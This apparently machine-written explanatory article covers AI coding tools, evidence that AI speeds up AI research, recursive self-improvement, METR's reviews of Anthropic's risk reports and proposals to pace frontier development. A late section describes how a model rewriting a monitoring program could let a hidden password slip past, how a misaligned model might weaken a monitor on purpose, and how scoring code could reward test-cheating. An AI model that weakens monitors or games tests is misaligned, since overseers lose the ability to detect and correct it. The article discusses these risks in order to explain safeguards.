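Few Americans say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement because of it. The 3% is only about 38 people, and it leaves out graduates whom nobody hired. Workers also may not know why their employer let them go.

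Some employers attribute job cuts to AI. The software company SUSE cut a tenth of its workforce in November, citing AI and automation, according to a ZDNET headline listed in DeFoor Report's *AI and Jobs* (2026). Other headlines on the page report that 478 job cuts at four media and technology companies had a common cause other than AI, and that employers asked back nearly 20% of the American workers they had replaced with AI. A company that wants to reassure its investors has a reason to blame AI rather than falling sales. These announcements are weak evidence of what AI has done, and they don't show how many of the lost jobs were in programming.

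Anthropic is still hiring engineers. Cherny told Platformer that his team was "constantly bottlenecked on good engineers" and was recruiting as fast as it could, and that many of Anthropic's customers were too. This shows that a company can have AI write nearly all its code and still want more engineers. But few other employers are growing as fast as Anthropic, and a company with flat sales has much less use for the extra output.

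### Which forecasts can already be judged

Some of Cherny's predictions fall due at the end of December 2026, and others are too vague to test.

| What he predicted | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Software engineer" starts to disappear as a title | End of 2026 | No sign of it in the hiring data |
| Everyone codes | End of 2026 | True of his team, by his account, but not of companies in general |
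| The change is painful for a lot of people | No date | Probably true for people seeking a first job |
| Some companies need fewer engineers, others more | No date | Fits almost any outcome |
| Engineers no longer need to understand the principles | February 2027 to February 2028 | Too early to say |
| 100 times more people make software | May 2029 | Too early to say |

Employers still hire software engineers by the tens of thousands and recruit product managers and designers separately. Since the start of 2023, openings have grown by 56% for product managers and 43% for engineers, while demand for designers is at a record low. Employers would have less reason to treat these jobs so differently if they were merging. Cherny could still defend the forecast about the title by pointing to the word "start", since a handful of companies advertising for builders would be enough to make it true.

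## What follows from an AI tool that writes its own code?

In Aspen in June 2026, Cherny said he thought Claude Code "might be the first product that actually just takes off", Goldman reported. He said it was writing all its own code, checking its own security and starting to have ideas about what to build next.

Four days earlier, Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself*, which discusses recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Cherny was describing something much more limited, though his remark could easily be mistaken for a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun.

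### What improves when Claude Code edits itself

Claude Code is the harness, and the model inside it is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that Anthropic sets by training. When Claude adds a feature to Claude Code, the weights don't change, so the model is no better at programming than before. It may get more done with a better tool, but there is a limit to how much a harness can help a given model.

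Programs that help to produce their own next version aren't new. Since the 1960s, programmers have written compilers in the languages those compilers translate, so each version can translate the source code of the next. A faster compiler saves its programmers some time, but no compiler has ever begun to improve itself at a runaway pace. Claude Code goes further because its model writes the changes and sometimes proposes them.

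Anthropic's researchers also have Claude write the programs that train new models and run experiments on them. If Claude helps them find a better training method, the next model will have better weights and may be more help in finding the method after that. People still choose the problems, decide which results to believe and approve the training. With recursive self-improvement, the model would do all of this too.

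| What happens | What gets better | What people still do | Does Cherny's claim show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool edits its own program | The harness | Set goals, approve changes | Yes |
| AI speeds up AI research | The next model | Choose problems, judge results | Only indirectly |
| Recursive self-improvement | Every later model | Nothing essential | No |

Cherny's claim is indirect evidence about AI research because his team makes a fairly small product and doesn't train models. A model that can write all of Claude Code can probably write much of the code for an experiment too. But that speeds up research only if writing code was slowing the researchers down.

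This changes little when Claude suggests features itself. Suppose an agent at the online shop reads customers' complaints, proposes free delivery on orders of $40 or more, and writes the code. Nobody asked for that feature, but somebody told the agent to read the complaints, and somebody has to decide whether the shop can afford free delivery.

### Why faster coding might mean faster AI research

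Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden new ideas. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and an agent can do much of that. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, a researcher has time to direct far more experiments when Claude writes the code and runs them.

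Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, not "a great leap". He is right that neither the 80% share of code nor the eightfold rise in output measures how fast Anthropic's models improve. But Anthropic also published three results about research itself.

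### Research toward a goal that people have set

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

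A 52-minute training run would therefore have taken about 17 minutes after Opus 4's changes and one minute after Mythos Preview's. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speedup. Specialists have already spent years making the code for Anthropic's large models faster, so Claude has much less left to improve there. The two models can still be compared, because both started from the same code.

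The second result comes from the 800-hour research project mentioned earlier, in which agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This stands in for a problem that people may face with future AI, when they have to train models that know more than they do. The weak model supplies answers, some of them wrong, and the strong model learns from them. The researchers measure success by how much of a gap the method closes:

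share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between them in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, those results would mean scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

Two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80 hours between them, a tenth of the time the agents had. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, so the project is good evidence that Claude can do research when a computer can score the result.

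### Choosing what to do next

The third result is about judgment. Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions in which its researchers had worked on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Each model proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

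Of these 129 comparisons, Opus 4.5 won 51% and Mythos Preview 64%. But Anthropic chose these moments because the person did badly in them. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

By a rough calculation from the two sets, the model's suggestion is better in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of all cases, where q is the share of a researcher's decisions that are poor rather than strong. Following the model at every step therefore makes sense only if more than about 68% of the researcher's decisions are poor. The model can still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

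*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an outside test from October, measured a similar skill against real results instead of another model's opinion. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The models and experts wrote no code themselves but described experiments to a separate agent, Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, which ran them and reported back. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours.

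The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, the model would reach it in about 17. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead may be small. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final scores are improving at the same rate as before.

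Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed them to give quick, clear feedback. Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

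*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the specific methods. The test is slightly unfair, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a failure. But both results agree with Anthropic's claim that people are still better at choosing problems and recognizing dead ends.

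### Computing power and review

Even a model with excellent judgment would have to wait for its experiments to run, and adding more agents doesn't help if all the chips are busy. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing the code for an experiment that then runs for eight days on the company's chips. If Claude writes the code instantly, each experiment takes eight days instead of ten, so the researcher completes only 1.25 times as many experiments in the same time.

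Claude can partly overcome this limit by using the chips better. If it also makes the training code twice as fast, the experiment takes four days and the gain is 2.5 times. If it chooses experiments well, the researcher needs fewer of them. The speed test and *TasteVal* are therefore better guides to the pace of AI research than a count of Claude's lines of code. But neither kind of saving can continue forever without more chips, and Anthropic accepts that computing power or energy might limit AI's progress.

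As with product code, people have to check the results, and a mistake in research can be harder to notice than one in a product. An experiment with a bug may still produce a number, and a team could spend weeks building on it.

### How much faster are the models improving?

The best evidence on the combined effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

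Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an index in which Anthropic combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. So AI seems to be speeding up AI research, but by far less than the eightfold rise in code might suggest.

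METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon be able to. That rules out recursive self-improvement at Anthropic as of October 2026, nearly a year after Cherny stopped writing code by hand.

Outsiders can't check the assessment, which is its main weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If so, judgment, computing power and review are slowing research less than critics expect, but the material Anthropic removed includes the details about bottlenecks.

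Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The word "naive" matters because the extrapolation relies on about one year of faster progress, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, and on the assumption that models will also learn to choose good problems. They may learn to do so, but a trend in benchmark scores can't show when that will happen.

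### When models write the code that trains and monitors models

Goldman reports that when someone in Aspen asked Cherny whether recursive self-improvement concerned him, he said yes: "It's one of the big risks for AI." Lichtenberg quotes the same answer but says the question was about how fast all this was moving. The two worries are closely related, because the faster models improve, the less time people have to find out whether a new one is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

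The danger exists even without full recursive self-improvement. Suppose a monitoring program reads everything Anthropic's agents do and alerts a person when one tries to copy a password. Claude rewrites the program to make it faster, and the new version skips very long commands. The tests pass because they use only short commands. If an agent later hides a password in a long command, no alert appears, and the people in charge see what they would see if every agent were behaving well. This error is harder to catch than the online shop's $5 delivery overcharge, which a customer could notice and report.

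A mistake in training code can spread further. During training, a program scores the model's answers, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. If Claude writes a scoring program that rewards code that cheats to pass its tests, the next model will cheat more. That model may then write and review the scoring program for its successor. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare misalignment (behavior that goes against what a model's developers intended) becomes more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

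In these examples Claude makes an honest mistake. A misaligned model might weaken a monitor on purpose, and another copy of the same model would be a poor choice to check its work. People can reduce both risks by continuing to closely read the code for training and monitoring, even if they stop reading the rest, and by regularly planting violations to see whether the monitor catches them. But if Claude writes and reviews most of this code, people's confidence in the next model depends partly on how reliable the current one is.

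### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

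If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement makes them less safe. METR later estimated that they are improving twice as fast as before. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

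Anthropic's policy also sets an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, judging that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

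Some people doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR shares a research center with staff from AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses its social ties to these staff and was still willing to publish criticism of Anthropic, but it can't require the company to change anything.

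### Proposals to slow down

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It conceded that this would be hard to check, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Giansiracusa doubted that the offer was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. Some critics also suspected a business motive, because Anthropic made the offer days after confidentially filing to go public.

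Many employees of leading AI companies want a way to slow down. In July, more than 1,000 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that OpenAI's chief scientist had signed but no chief executives had.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these proposals, the waiting period most directly addresses AI that speeds up AI research, because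 it would give people time to study a new model before relying on its code.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay under such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as programming and is scored.
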